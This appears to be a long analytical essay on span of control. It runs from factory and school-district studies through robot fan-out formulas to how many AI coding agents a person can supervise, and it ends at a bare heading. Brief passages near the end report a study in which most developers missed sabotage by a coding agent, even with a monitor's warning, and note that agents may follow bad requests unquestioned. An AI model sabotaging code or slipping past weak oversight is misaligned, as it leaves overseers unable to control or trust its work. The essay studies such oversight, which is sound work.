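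The data came from department managers in retail stores. Mintzberg describes the four measures of span of control that Ouchi and Dowling used. The first was the raw number of salespeople per manager. The second counted only the time managers spent on the selling floor. The third, which Ouchi and Dowling considered the most reliable, also included the time that buyers (the staff who choose the stock) spent helping with daily supervision. The fourth kept this adjustment and also converted part-time salespeople into full-time equivalents.

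An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Department A has twelve salespeople, eight of whom work half-time. Its manager spends half the week on the floor, and a buyer spends a quarter of the week helping to supervise. Department B has sixteen full-time salespeople and a manager who is always on the floor, with no help from buyers.

| Measure | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
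| Salespeople per manager | 12 | 16 |
| Adjusted for the manager's time on the floor | 24 | 16 |
| Adjusted for the buyer's help as well | 16 | 16 |
| The same, with full-time equivalents | About 11 | 16 |

Department A's span can be narrower than Department B's, wider or the same, depending on how span is measured. If many stores differ in these ways, each measure will rank them in a different order and so correlate differently with their other characteristics. In the stores Ouchi and Dowling studied, the measure they preferred correlated significantly with both of their signs of a professional sales force.

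This is a reason to be careful when comparing averages from different studies. The Texas school districts that Meier and Bohte examined averaged 13.8 teachers per administrator, almost the same as the 13 workers per supervisor in Woodward's process firms. The similarity doesn't show that schools are organized like refineries, because a full-time classroom teacher and a night-shift operator may take up very different amounts of a supervisor's time.

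A comparison within one study is safer, as long as the measure is off by about the same amount in every group, but this may not be true of Woodward's groups. Suppose that supervisors in unit production spent half their time on their own technical work, while foremen in mass production spent all of theirs on supervision. Adjusting for time would then raise the span in unit production from 23 to 46, close to the 48 in mass production. The real adjustment would probably be smaller, because much of a unit supervisor's technical work is solving problems that subordinates bring. Still, some of the gap may reflect how much time supervisors had for their subordinates rather than how much attention each subordinate needed.

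Differences in measurement, such as how researchers count shifts, can also make two studies disagree about causes. This may partly explain why the results of the repeat surveys conflict.

### Spans in Texas school districts

Meier and Bohte tested Gulick's proposal about the diversity, stability and spread of the work, which he called diversity of function, time and space. They used records from 1994 to 1997 for the 678 school districts with more than 500 students, which gave them about 2,700 cases, each covering one district in one year.

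They examined two levels. The first-line span, the number of teachers per administrator, ranged from 3 to 30.5. The middle-management span, the number of school administrators per administrator in the district's central office, averaged only 2.4.

Meier and Bohte used an index to measure the ethnic diversity of each district's students. They squared the percentage of students in each ethnic group, added the squares and subtracted the total from 10,000. The index is zero if all the students belong to one group and about 6,667 if they divide evenly among three. Meier and Bohte used it to represent how varied the teachers' tasks were. They calculated similar indexes for teaching programs, such as special and vocational education, and for staff roles, such as teachers, aides and administrators.

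The table gives the direction of each relationship after adjusting for the other variables. "Unclear" means the relationship was not statistically significant at the usual level.

| Where a district had more | First-line spans were | Middle-management spans were |
|---|---|---|
| Student diversity | Narrower | Wider |
| Diversity of teaching programs | Wider | Wider |
| Diversity of staff roles | Narrower | Narrower |
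| Staff in total | Wider | Wider |
| School sites | Unclear | Unclear |
| Teacher turnover | Narrower | Unclear |
| Growth in enrollment | Unclear | Unclear |
| Teaching experience | Wider | Narrower |

Meier and Bohte suggested that the levels differ because the lower ones absorb most of the variety and instability. A principal has to train and watch new teachers, for example, but a central-office administrator deals with the principal and may hardly notice the turnover. They offered a similar explanation for the wide spans in districts with many teaching programs. If specialist teachers take the students who need them, the principal doesn't have to deal with each kind of student separately.

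They recommended narrow first-line spans where production technologies are diverse, which contradicts their own finding that more diverse teaching programs were associated with wider spans.

Student diversity is the study's closest measure of the difference between custom and routine work, since Meier and Bohte reasoned that varied inputs lead an organization to treat more of them as unique cases. Greater diversity was associated with a narrower span, as they expected, but the effect was small. The predicted first-line span was only about three-quarters of a teacher smaller in a district with three equal ethnic groups than in a district with one group. Ethnic composition is a crude measure of how differently students need to be taught, though, so the true effect of varied work could be larger.

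Size had a clearer relationship with spans. If the study used the natural logarithm of staff numbers, a district with twice as many staff had about 1.2 more teachers per administrator. The number of school sites, which is much closer to what Gulick meant by space, had no clear relationship with spans at either level. The finding that space matters therefore depends on total staff, which Gulick did not discuss.

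The strong result for staff roles is harder to interpret. Meier and Bohte concluded that first-line administrators supervise fewer people when the staff is more varied, but their measure of span counts only teachers. A principal with twelve teachers and eight aides has the same measured span as one with twelve teachers and no aides. Hiring another administrator in place of a teacher also narrows the measured span, and it normally raises the diversity of roles because administrators are one of the categories in that index. Part of the relationship therefore comes from how Meier and Bohte defined the two measures.

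Repeated records of the same districts may also have made some results look more certain than they were. The statistical model allowed for differences between years, but this doesn't make four records of one district independent. In the worst case, where nothing relevant changed in any district over the four years, the study would have only 678 separate cases, and its *t*-scores (each estimate divided by its standard error) would be about twice as high as they should be. After correction, the first-line results for staff roles and total staff, with reported *t*-scores of 14 and 30, would still be well above two, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but those for student diversity, teaching programs and teacher turnover would fall below it.

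The regression explained about a third of the variation in first-line spans. The districts all did the same general kind of work, so most of the variation came from factors outside both Woodward's categories and Gulick's three variables.

### Typical spans and performance

Meier and Bohte also tested Woodward's finding that successful organizations are close to the average for their type. They used the regressions to estimate each district's expected spans from its size, diversity and stability, and measured how far its actual spans were from these. If Woodward was right, students should have scored lower on standardized tests in districts far from the expected spans. They scored slightly higher, after adjusting for student poverty, teachers' salaries, class size and several other factors.

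Wider spans went with better scores at both levels. The association was weak, since five more teachers per administrator corresponded to an average score only about half a point higher. These results also have the same problem with repeated records, and districts with fewer difficulties may need fewer administrators. So the study is decent evidence against the idea that typical spans are best, at least among organizations that do similar work, but not strong evidence that schools would improve if they cut administrators.

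The effect of a wide span on performance may depend on the task. *Structure and the Performance of Public Organizations* (2001) examined how spans affect performance when tasks vary in difficulty. Outside the public sector, *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* found nearly the reverse of the Texas result. Across the several sites studied, small spans improved flight departures and coordination among subordinates.

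Interdependence could explain why the two studies differ. Most teachers work alone in their classrooms, so a principal with many teachers doesn't have to coordinate every lesson. The people who prepare a flight depend on each other's work and share one departure time, so Mintzberg's hypothesis about mutual adjustment would predict small groups. However, neither study isolated the effect of interdependence, and airlines differ from schools in many other ways.

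## Models and experiments on how many one supervisor can handle

Surveys record the spans organizations have. To find the largest workable span, economists have started from how often workers need help, and robotics researchers from how long a machine can run unattended. Both treat the supervisor's time as the limit. If each subordinate takes up a tenth of it, the supervisor can handle at most ten.

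### Spans in a hierarchy of knowledge

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) treats an organization as a way of getting problems to people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This avoids having to teach every worker to handle rare cases, but it takes up the specialists' time.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) simplifies the model to two levels, workers and their supervisors, and derives the span of control in three steps.

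1. Each worker meets one task per period and refers a share *p* of these tasks upward.
2. Each referral takes a fraction *h* of a period, so each worker takes up *hp* of a supervisor's time.
3. *N* workers therefore need *Nhp* supervisors, and the span is *N*/(*Nhp*) = 1/(*hp*).

Suppose each worker does one task an hour and each referral takes the supervisor 12 minutes, so that *h* = 0.2. If workers refer half their tasks (*p* = 0.5), each worker takes up six minutes of the supervisor's hour, and the span is 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. If they refer one task in twenty (*p* = 0.05), each worker takes up 36 seconds, and the span is 100.

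The workers in these two cases could be equally knowledgeable. Suppose they have all learned to handle the thirty most common problems in their trade. Those thirty might make up 95 percent of the problems they meet in routine work but only half in custom work.

The firm can also change *p* by training its workers to handle more kinds of problems. In the model, it trains them until teaching one more kind costs as much as the supervisors' time it saves is worth. If learning becomes cheaper, workers refer fewer problems and spans widen.

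Faster communication can either widen or narrow the span. Suppose a new telephone system halves the time per referral, from 0.2 to 0.1. If workers still refer one task in twenty, the span doubles from 100 to 200. But because asking now takes less time, the firm may rely on it more and train its workers less. If they come to refer one task in ten, the span returns to 100, and if they refer one in five, it falls to 50.

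The formula counts only the time a supervisor spends on referrals. It assumes that workers recognize the tasks they can't handle and that nobody needs to check the rest. If the supervisor also spends one minute checking each task, the span of 10 falls to about 9, but the span of 100 falls to about 38. Checking therefore reduces the span most where the work is routine, because referrals take so little time there.

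### Woodward's three types in the formula

We can use the formula in reverse to calculate how much of a supervisor's time each worker would have to take up to produce Woodward's average spans. The table assumes that supervisors work eight hours a day and do nothing but answer referrals. The last row keeps *h* at 0.2.

| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-line span | 23 | 48 | 13 |
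| Supervisor's time per worker per day | 21 minutes | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Share of tasks referred | 22% | 10% | 38% |

The figures for unit and mass production are believable, since a worker building a prototype could easily need twice as much of the supervisor's time as one on an assembly line. But the fit is only loose, because nobody measured *h* or *p* in Woodward's factories, and one can reproduce any pair of spans by choosing suitable values for them.

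The figure for process production is much harder to believe, because the operators of an automated plant should have few problems to bring to a supervisor. In the earlier chemical plant example, each operator had one two-hour problem every twenty days, or six minutes a day on average. The formula gives a span of 80, six times Woodward's average.

Automation can explain part of the gap. Bloom and colleagues extended their model to machines that take over the most routine tasks, and concluded that the span would not change because the supervisor still handles the same tasks. This holds if the firm keeps its workers. Suppose instead that machines do three-quarters of the tasks, all of them routine, and the firm keeps only a quarter of its workers. The number of referrals stays the same, so each remaining worker makes four times as many, and a span of 100 falls to 25. But if each remaining worker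 still makes few referrals, the formula still predicts a wide span.

The formula omits two things that matter in such plants. One is crew size, which depends on the equipment. If a supervisor could handle 80 operators but the plant needs only six on a shift, the span is six.

The other is the cost of a missed fault. The formula assumes that a supervisor can be busy all day and that delay in handling a problem does no harm. Suppose a shift at the same chemical plant has 26 operators whose problems arise at random times. With a single supervisor, about 27 percent of problems arise while he or she is already dealing with another. With two supervisors in charge of 13 operators each, this falls to about 14 percent. The plant has 1.3 problems a day on average, so the second supervisor prevents roughly one delay every six days. If a delay costs more than six days of a supervisor's pay, as it easily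 could in a plant that might have to shut down, the firm should hire the second supervisor even though both will be idle most of the time.

### Information technology and plant managers' spans

Bloom and colleagues tested the model's predictions on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how many people reported to them directly, which decisions they could make without head office, and how much workers controlled their own pace and tasks. The researchers then matched the answers with records of each firm's software and networks.

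They chose three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems combine a company's data on orders, stocks, production and finance, so managers can more easily find things out for themselves. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) does something similar for workers on the shop floor. Leased lines and similar networks connect a firm's sites, which makes it easier to ask someone else. The table shows how firms with each technology differed from otherwise similar firms. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant.

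| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAD/CAM | Unclear | Higher | About 17% wider |
| Network | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |

This mostly matches the model's predictions. Technologies that help people find answers were associated with more decisions at lower levels, and networks were associated with fewer. The model makes no firm prediction about how networks affect spans, since making questions easier to ask can widen a span or narrow it.

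The CAD/CAM result is the most relevant to spans of control, but it is rather fragile. Only about 2 percent of the firms had such software, so the estimate probably depends on around twenty of them. Its margin of error runs from almost no difference to a span about 36 percent wider. For ERP and networks, the researchers could check whether the technology was the cause by using outside influences on its adoption, such as a firm's distance from the German town where the leading ERP company began. They had no similar check for CAD/CAM, and firms with capable workers may be more likely to buy it.

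The study also measured a different span from Woodward's. A typical plant manager had six or seven direct reports, close to the classical limit, and many were presumably managers themselves. The survey did not cover foremen's spans, where the effect should be largest if CAD/CAM saves supervisors' time by helping workers solve their own problems.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can keep usefully at work. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it for robots from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to

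interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time),

and fan-out is one divided by this share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each machine runs for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can handle 30/5 + 1 = 7 machines. By the time the person has attended to all seven in turn, the first has run for 30 minutes and needs attention again. At any moment, six machines are running and the person is attending to the other one.

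This is the same idea as in Garicano's model. Each machine takes up a seventh of the person's time, so *hp* is 1/7 and the span is 7. The robotics version is easier to apply to machines because it doesn't require dividing their work into tasks.

Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* gives two examples that resemble the extremes of custom and routine work. A car needs steering almost constantly, so nobody can drive more than one at a time. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for days or months. If setup takes one day and the robot runs for 60, the formula gives a fan-out of 61. A long production run similarly spreads preparation time over a long period when the machine needs little attention.

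A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so it needs attention less often but gets less done. A more independent robot may also need more elaborate instructions. If a machine runs for an hour but takes 20 minutes to instruct, its fan-out is 4, compared with 7 for the machine that runs for half as long.

### Queues, switching and linked tasks

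The fan-out of 7 assumes that machines never need help at the same time. If running times and interaction times instead vary randomly, with the same averages of 30 and five minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about eight minutes for each machine that stops. On average, fewer than five of the seven machines are running, rather than six. The person is still idle for almost a fifth of the time, because sometimes no machine needs help.

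The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between machines. Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps should take longer with more robots. If each additional machine adds half a minute to every interaction, the fan-out falls from 7 to about 5.

The loss can be greater if the machines depend on each other. Suppose the seven form a production line, so all of them must stop whenever one needs attention. For every 30 minutes of running, the line stops seven times for five minutes each. The machines then run 30 minutes out of every 65, or 46 percent of the time, whereas independent machines that never wait run 86 percent of the time.

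Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each machine waits five minutes for attention, the fan-out in our example falls from 7 to 4. Cummings and Mitchell distinguished between waiting in a queue and waiting because the person hasn't noticed that a machine needs help. The second kind can happen when the person is overloaded or has so little to do that their attention wanders.

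Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones started with routes and targets already planned. The participant watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and in some cases armed and fired the weapons. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67 percent, mainly because people failed to notice problems.

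The prediction fell by 36 percent even with a highly automated system in which people dealt only with exceptions. Automation had shortened the queues, but people still had to notice the exceptions. This is a serious problem for any estimate based only on how rarely a machine needs help. In our example, a 36 percent reduction would lower the fan-out from 7 to between 4 and 5.

However, everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four drones. The lower figures were calculated from their delays, not found by testing how many drones people could handle, and the delays might have been different with two drones or ten. Cummings and Mitchell described the formula as an upper limit rather than an accurate prediction.

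They also cited several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Both formulas assume that the supervisor can be busy all the time, so a 70 percent limit alone would reduce a fan-out of 7 to about 5. In 2010, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators directing robots together and found some support for leaving slack, because the operators seemed more effective when they worked below their maximum capacity.

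### Simulated robots in mazes

Olsen and Wood tested the idea of fan-out with people who directed simulated robots through mazes. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots, raced to find ten targets, and the fastest won cash prizes. The simplest of the three kinds of robot headed for the point its user had chosen and stopped at the first obstacle. The second kind could bounce off obstacles, and the third could see a short distance ahead and plan a way around them. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

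| Kind of robot | Fan-out with many obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out depended on both the robot's ability and the difficulty of the task. In the harder mazes, people kept more than three times as many planning robots active as simple ones. Having fewer obstacles nearly doubled the fan-out of the planning robots but barely changed that of the simple ones. This suggests that easier work widens a span most when the subordinate can already handle most of what comes up.

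The user interface also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood made the display smaller, so that people had to scroll around the maze, the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The robots and mazes were the same, but people took longer to find out what was happening and to give commands.

In their first attempts at measurement, Olsen and Wood timed how long robots could run on their own from random starting points, but these times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Some users saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early, and others didn't trust it to get around small obstacles. A machine's neglect time therefore depends partly on its supervisor's trust, and a supervisor who steps in unnecessarily will have a smaller fan-out with the same machine.

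Crowding, as well as attention, limited how many robots a person could use. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way, and people could use only a few. The researchers had to spread them around the edge of the maze to find out how many a person could direct. The process supervisor with six operators is likewise limited by something other than attention.

Olsen and Wood's figures apply to one kind of search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites their finding of diminishing returns after about eight robots, but also reports tasks in which performance did not level off as the number of robots grew, even though those robots had no autonomy.

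### Swarms of a hundred robots

The largest numbers come from field exercises that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organized at army training sites for urban combat. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's "swarm commander", who directed about a hundred drones and ground vehicles. According to Oregon State University, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors, and the researchers combined five components of workload into an overall estimate.

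The estimate frequently passed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that each overload lasted only a few minutes. Short overloads may do little harm if the vehicles can carry on or wait safely. They would matter much more in a chemical plant, where a fault could become dangerous in those few minutes.

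One person could direct a hundred robots, far more than in the maze experiments, because the commander didn't steer the vehicles individually. Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments to it. If one play sends out ten vehicles, runs for 30 minutes and needs five minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of seven plays, or 70 vehicles. The number of plays is then a better guide to the commander's workload than the number of vehicles.

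Another team in the same program set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the four years of exercises at five training ranges that came before this test, during which the team repeatedly revised its system and user interface. The commanders in these programs were therefore trained and had purpose-built equipment, so the results show that such numbers are possible, but not that an ordinary supervisor could manage them.

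In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the number of robots changes. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participant had to report its color and rate the workload from 1 to 7. The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. The second used 8 to 24 drones and made larger changes.

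Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. But people tended to rate the same number of drones as more work when the previous clip had shown a slightly larger swarm than when it had shown a slightly smaller one. Hunt and colleagues interpreted this as workload left over from that clip, but people may simply have given a rating close to their last one.

Larger changes affected performance. People were less accurate after an increase of eight drones than when the number had stayed the same, and more accurate after a decrease of eight. So someone who can manage a steady 20 drones may do worse just after the number jumps from 12 to 20.

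Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task tested only whether people could keep track of moving objects. In practice, software could report a missing drone, and the operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The researchers also note that the number of robots one person can handle varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behavior that a universal limit is impractical.

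Software can also take over part of the supervisor's job. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, described a hierarchy of AI agents that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A human sets the goals and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system. The software coordinates 200 aircraft, but that doesn't mean one person can supervise that many. If each aircraft needed one 90-second approval an hour, a person could handle only 40. To supervise all 200, the person would have to approve actions in groups or let the software decide more of them.

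Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that AI agents can make supervision harder in other ways. Their reasoning is hard to see, they change as they accumulate memory, and they delegate work to each other. Richard and colleagues think these traits weaken the operator's understanding of the system, leave less time to intervene and add to the supervisory load. The argument comes from a review of testing methods, not an experiment on workload. In the fan-out formula, a weaker understanding would lengthen the interaction time and could lengthen the wait before the operator notices a problem. The neglect time might also vary, since an agent that accumulates memory may behave differently from one week to the next.

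## Bespoke and routine work by AI agents

How Woodward's figures apply to AI agents depends on whether an agent is more like a worker in her factories or part of an automated plant. If it is like a worker, the person directing it is like a foreman, who should be able to direct only a few agents on custom work but many on routine work. If it is like part of an automated plant, a few people watch the whole system, and the number of agents in it may be of little use for estimating how many people the work needs.

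### Workers or parts of a plant

An AI agent is most like a worker when the work is bespoke. If an agent makes an animated video to advertise one company's new product, someone has to find out what the client wants, explain it to the agent and judge the result. Little of that effort helps with the next client's video. This is much like supervising a craftsman in unit production.

Replacing an outdated component in thousands of programs is closer to mass production, because engineers can work out the method once and reuse it for most of the replacements. *Human-Agent Ratio* (Shah, 2026), a guide from the software company Augment Code, illustrates such work with Spotify's coding agent, Honk. Spotify has merged more than 1,500 of Honk's changes into its software, and people are still responsible for reviewing them.

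Some agents work continuously. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes a hypothetical supply chain in which agents handle end-to-end logistics while people guide the system, resolve exceptions and manage relations with suppliers. Those people are more like refinery operators than foremen.

| Kind of work | Example | What takes the person's time | Best measure of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
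| Bespoke | A video for one client | Explaining the job and judging the result | Projects in progress |
| Routine | Replacing a component in many programs | Setting up the method and reviewing changes | Changes to review |
| Continuous | Running a supply chain | Watching the system and handling disruptions | Exceptions per shift |

An agent is a less natural unit to count than a factory worker, who can't work at two benches at once. Engineers could build the same supply chain system with three agents or thirty. If the same late shipments reached the same supervisor either way, the span of control would be ten times larger with thirty agents, but the supervisor's work would be the same.

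Routine work has a milder version of this problem. One agent could replace the component in 500 programs one after another, or 500 copies could each handle one program. The choice depends mostly on how soon the company wants the job done, and either way someone has 500 changes to review. The number of agents is therefore most informative for bespoke work, where each agent usually has a separate job that the person has to understand.

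### Speed and waiting

Foremen in mass production spent part of their time dealing with workers' illnesses and quarrels and arranging their holidays. AI agents don't create this work, so a supervisor's span of control over agents should be wider.

Faster agents, by contrast, narrow the supervisor's span of control. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes over each task, and a person then spends ten minutes checking the result and setting up the next task. The fan-out formula gives 60/10 + 1 = 7 agents. If a faster agent does the same task in 15 minutes, the formula gives only 2.5. The person still gets through six tasks an hour in both cases, so the narrower span doesn't reduce the amount of work done.

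Agents can write code faster than their supervisors can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, reading the code takes three and a half times as long as writing it. Someone who reads every line therefore can't keep up with even one agent that writes all day. Agents also spend time searching and running tests, which gives the reader some chance to catch up.

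An agent that has stopped to ask a question also costs little until it resumes, whereas a company pays a worker who stands idle until the foreman is free. It can therefore make sense to start more agents than one can keep busy. If someone has twelve open sessions but only three are running, the fan-out is three.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Workers who learned the same method may all misapply it, but copies of one AI model are likely to share more of their errors. A hundred agents running the same model may all misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

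A hypothetical fleet of 300 driverless taxis shows how this affects staffing. If each taxi needs two minutes of remote help every five hours, the fleet generates two hours of work per hour. Three people can handle that with time to spare, which works out to 100 taxis per person. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights in one district, and 60 taxis need help at the same time. Helping them all takes two hours of work, so with three people on duty the last taxi waits about 40 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average ratio of taxis to staff would miss this problem.

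If someone could direct all 60 taxis with one instruction, the delay might last only a few minutes. Shared errors therefore narrow the span when someone has to repair each case separately, but do much less harm when one correction fixes them all.

Routine work can also be easier to inspect when the mistakes are identical. If all 1,000 replacements of a component contain the same mistake, an engineer can find it by looking at one. If only ten of the 1,000 are wrong, each in a different way, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them.

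Shared errors are a serious weakness when agents review each other's work. If each reviewing agent misses one mistake in ten, two agents whose errors are independent would both miss only one in a hundred, but two that miss the same mistakes would still miss one in ten. *The Work Behind Delegation*, a 2026 study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes one developer who has models from several providers audit each other for this reason.

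### Work that is easy to do and hard to check

A foreman might check a standard part just by trying it in a gauge, but an agent's work may take much longer to check than to produce. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability among the features of a task that should affect how people delegate it. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either expensive human oversight or an agent that people have good reason to trust.

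This difference is separate from the one between bespoke and routine work. The proof of a new theorem is highly bespoke, yet a computer can check every step, and a person only has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Summarizing a customer's complaint is routine, but someone has to read the complaint to be certain that the summary leaves out nothing important. If every summary has to be right, one person might therefore be able to direct more agents on proofs than on summaries.

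Collins and Hull found that task complexity predicted foremen's spans of control better than the type of production did. With AI agents, a supervisor's span may depend more on how hard the work is to check than on how hard it is to do.

Agents also don't always stop when they should. Garicano's model assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve and refer them upward. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent trained to follow instructions and please its user may carry out a bad request without questioning it. If agents refer few problems because they fail to notice them, the formula will give a span too wide to be workable.

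People may not notice the problems either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than a hundred developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, but the result shows that a person can appear to supervise an agent while having very little control over it.

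### Agents as first-line supervisors

Agents can take over some of the supervision. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes a design in which one agent divides a job among others, checks their results against agreed goals and summarizes them for a person. If two results conflict, for example because a flight lands after an evening show starts, the system pauses the affected work, suggests fixes and lets the person choose. Zhou argues that this takes less effort than directing each agent separately, but had not yet tested the design with users.

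Some developers already work in a similar way. *The Work Behind Delegation* describes a developer who built a relay that passes messages between two agents and stops and alerts the developer if anything unusual happens. Others keep part of the work for themselves, including one who periodically rewrites a risky piece of code without the agent's help to keep track of how the program works.

Agents that supervise other agents save a person's time only if they settle most problems themselves. Suppose 50 agents each raise one problem an hour, and each problem takes a person five minutes. That is 250 minutes of work per hour, so the supervising agents must settle at least 76 percent of the problems for one person to handle the rest. The person also needs some assurance that the supervising agents settled their share correctly.

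This arrangement also makes the person's span unclear. Someone who directs five supervising agents, each with ten agents below it, has a span of control of five, since only five report directly, but another person with the same arrangement might claim to manage fifty-five agents.

A person with several layers of agents below them may be more comparable to Woodward's middle managers than to her foremen. Middle managers had their widest spans in unit production and their narrowest in process production, so we would then expect wider spans for custom work than for routine work, the reverse of what the foremen's figures suggest. This is a weak basis for a prediction, because middle managers in mass production spent much of their time with staff specialists, and someone directing agents may have no such duties. Still, we can't simply apply the foremen's figures to a person in this position.

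### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. They found that oversight begins well before there is any work to check. Developers set limits on what an agent may do, plan the job with it, sometimes watch it work, and then review the result.

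The developers rarely watched their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers broke their projects into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Small tasks are easier to review, but the developer has to return to the agent sooner. In the fan-out formula, interaction time and neglect time both fall, so the span could widen or narrow.

Corrections took longer than a single review would suggest, because each time an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review all of its code again in case it had changed something else. One developer found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If a review takes ten minutes and a typical task needs three rounds, the interaction time is at least 30 minutes, and an agent that works for an hour per task has a fan-out of no more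 than three.

How carefully developers reviewed an agent's code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line when an agent changed an established program with many connected parts. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is nearly the reverse of what Woodward's categories would suggest. Prototypes are one of her clearest examples of unit production, but the developers supervised them much less closely than fairly ordinary changes to important programs, because a mistake in a demonstration does little harm.

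The developers also saved time by trusting indirect evidence. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent had followed its plan. One worked in an unfamiliar programming language and admitted they couldn't judge the code. Such shortcuts let a developer supervise more agents from day to day, but the interviews don't show how many mistakes get through as a result.

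Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count how many agents each developer ran. They interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025, and 12 of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the findings may not describe other workplaces or later agents well.

### How many agents developers run at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at a research organization, all of whom regularly used several coding agents in parallel. Three sessions at once was the most common number, reported by eight of the 14, and most people ran between two and four. The most that each person had ever run ranged from three to eight. One person also used a cloud service to send small, isolated problems to 20 sessions.

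That last case is the closest the study comes to comparing different kinds of work. It fits what we would expect from Woodward, but it concerns one person, and the problems were small and separate as well as presumably more routine. Any of these features could explain the larger number.

The developers in the study usually ran two to four sessions at once, far fewer than even the 13 subordinates of Woodward's average process supervisor and closer to the classical limit of five or six. The figure is probably too high for most developers, because the researchers had invited people with long experience of running more than two sessions at once.

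Most of the developers began running agents in parallel to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. As agents become faster, that waiting time shrinks. One developer reported running five or six at a time and "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". That developer's workable span was probably not much higher than six.

Keeping the tasks separate also mattered. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change the same parts of a program. One had found that when tasks overlapped, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another. This agrees with Thompson's idea that work with fewer links between its parts needs less coordination.

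Even so, people often failed to notice that an agent had stopped to ask a question or run into an error. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had the same difficulty.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with this. It shows which tasks depend on each other and which agents need attention, and it keeps a record of each session. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on one small program with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it.

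| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |

The tool therefore widened the span by about one agent for the same people doing similar work. But it didn't significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents. Seeing what several agents are doing is evidently easier than judging or correcting their work.

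The experiment's design also limited how many agents participants ran at once. Each program had six tasks, but two changed the same file and another depended on an earlier task. At most four could sensibly run at once at the start, so an average peak of 3.25 was close to the maximum. Participants also didn't have to review code or merge changes into a shared program. In ordinary work, those duties would leave less time for running agents.

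### Output and freelance projects

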